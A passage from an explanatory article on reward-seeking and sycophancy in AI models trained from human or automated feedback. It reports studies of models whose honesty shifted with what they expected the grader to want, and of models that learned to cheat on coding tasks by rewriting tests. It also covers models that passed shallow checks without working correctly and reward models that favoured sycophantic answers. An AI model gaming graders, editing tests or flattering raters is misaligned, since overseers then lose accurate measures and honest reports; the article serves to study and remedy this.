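So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In a choice between two coding styles, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

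The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and some models did not reliably recall the new facts during a task. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it correctly identified those trained to please the grader and the leadership. But on three of four tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. A negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might not have worked.

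Other models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

Reward-seeking violates the assumption that the rater sees what matters, but in an unusual way. The rater may see everything the model did, but not what it would have done if it had expected a different judgement. Comparisons can expose a model that wrongly predicts the grader's judgement, but one that predicts it correctly gets the same reward as a model with the intended aims. Collecting more comparisons could even give a reward-seeking model more practice at predicting the grader.

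### What the early researchers could have foreseen

Akrour and colleagues came closest in 2014, when they pointed out that a learner cannot detect an error if the rater consistently prefers the wrong behaviour. The raters who approved of the hand made this kind of error, but Akrour and colleagues were concerned with raters' competence, not with a robot that exploits their mistakes. Their method already made such exploitation possible, because the robot searched for behaviour that would score well and then showed it to the rater.

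The experiments of 2005 to 2014 gave the problem little chance to appear. Most of the raters were programs that read positions and speeds directly from the simulator, so no camera angle could have affected their ratings. The policies were also too simple for flattery or reward-seeking. A small neural network that steers a robot through a maze might find a trick by accident, but it cannot invent statistics or praise the rater's judgement. Reward-seeking is harder still, because the model must have some idea that a grader exists. Researchers could, however, have asked what a human rater might fail to see.

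### Helping the rater

The most direct remedy is to give the judge the missing information, as the white lines did for the hand and the full passages did for the reading task. Where the correct answer is known, training can reward it directly. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, and found that the models' answers became more accurate and that the wrong ones misled people far less often.

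Such checks need to be thorough. In the main programming experiment, the reward also came from an automatic check, but it covered only two easy tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without being correct. Redwood's models went further and rewrote the tests. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job, have no answer that a program could check.

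Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 2's reward model with a perfect judge, one that always preferred truthful answers. They had a deliberately sycophantic model generate 4,096 answers to each misconception, from which each judge selected one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time with the reward model and about 25 per cent of the time with the perfect judge. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the perfect judge did.

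Other researchers have tried having AI help human raters by writing tests for a program, criticizing an answer or debating both sides of a question. These methods could reveal errors that a hurried rater would miss. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies had not tried them on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

When an AI judge replaces the human rater, its instructions can still lead it to reward sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might have this effect. For each value, they wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasized it and another that played it down, then trained a small language model on each set. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the criteria that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers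 had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions.
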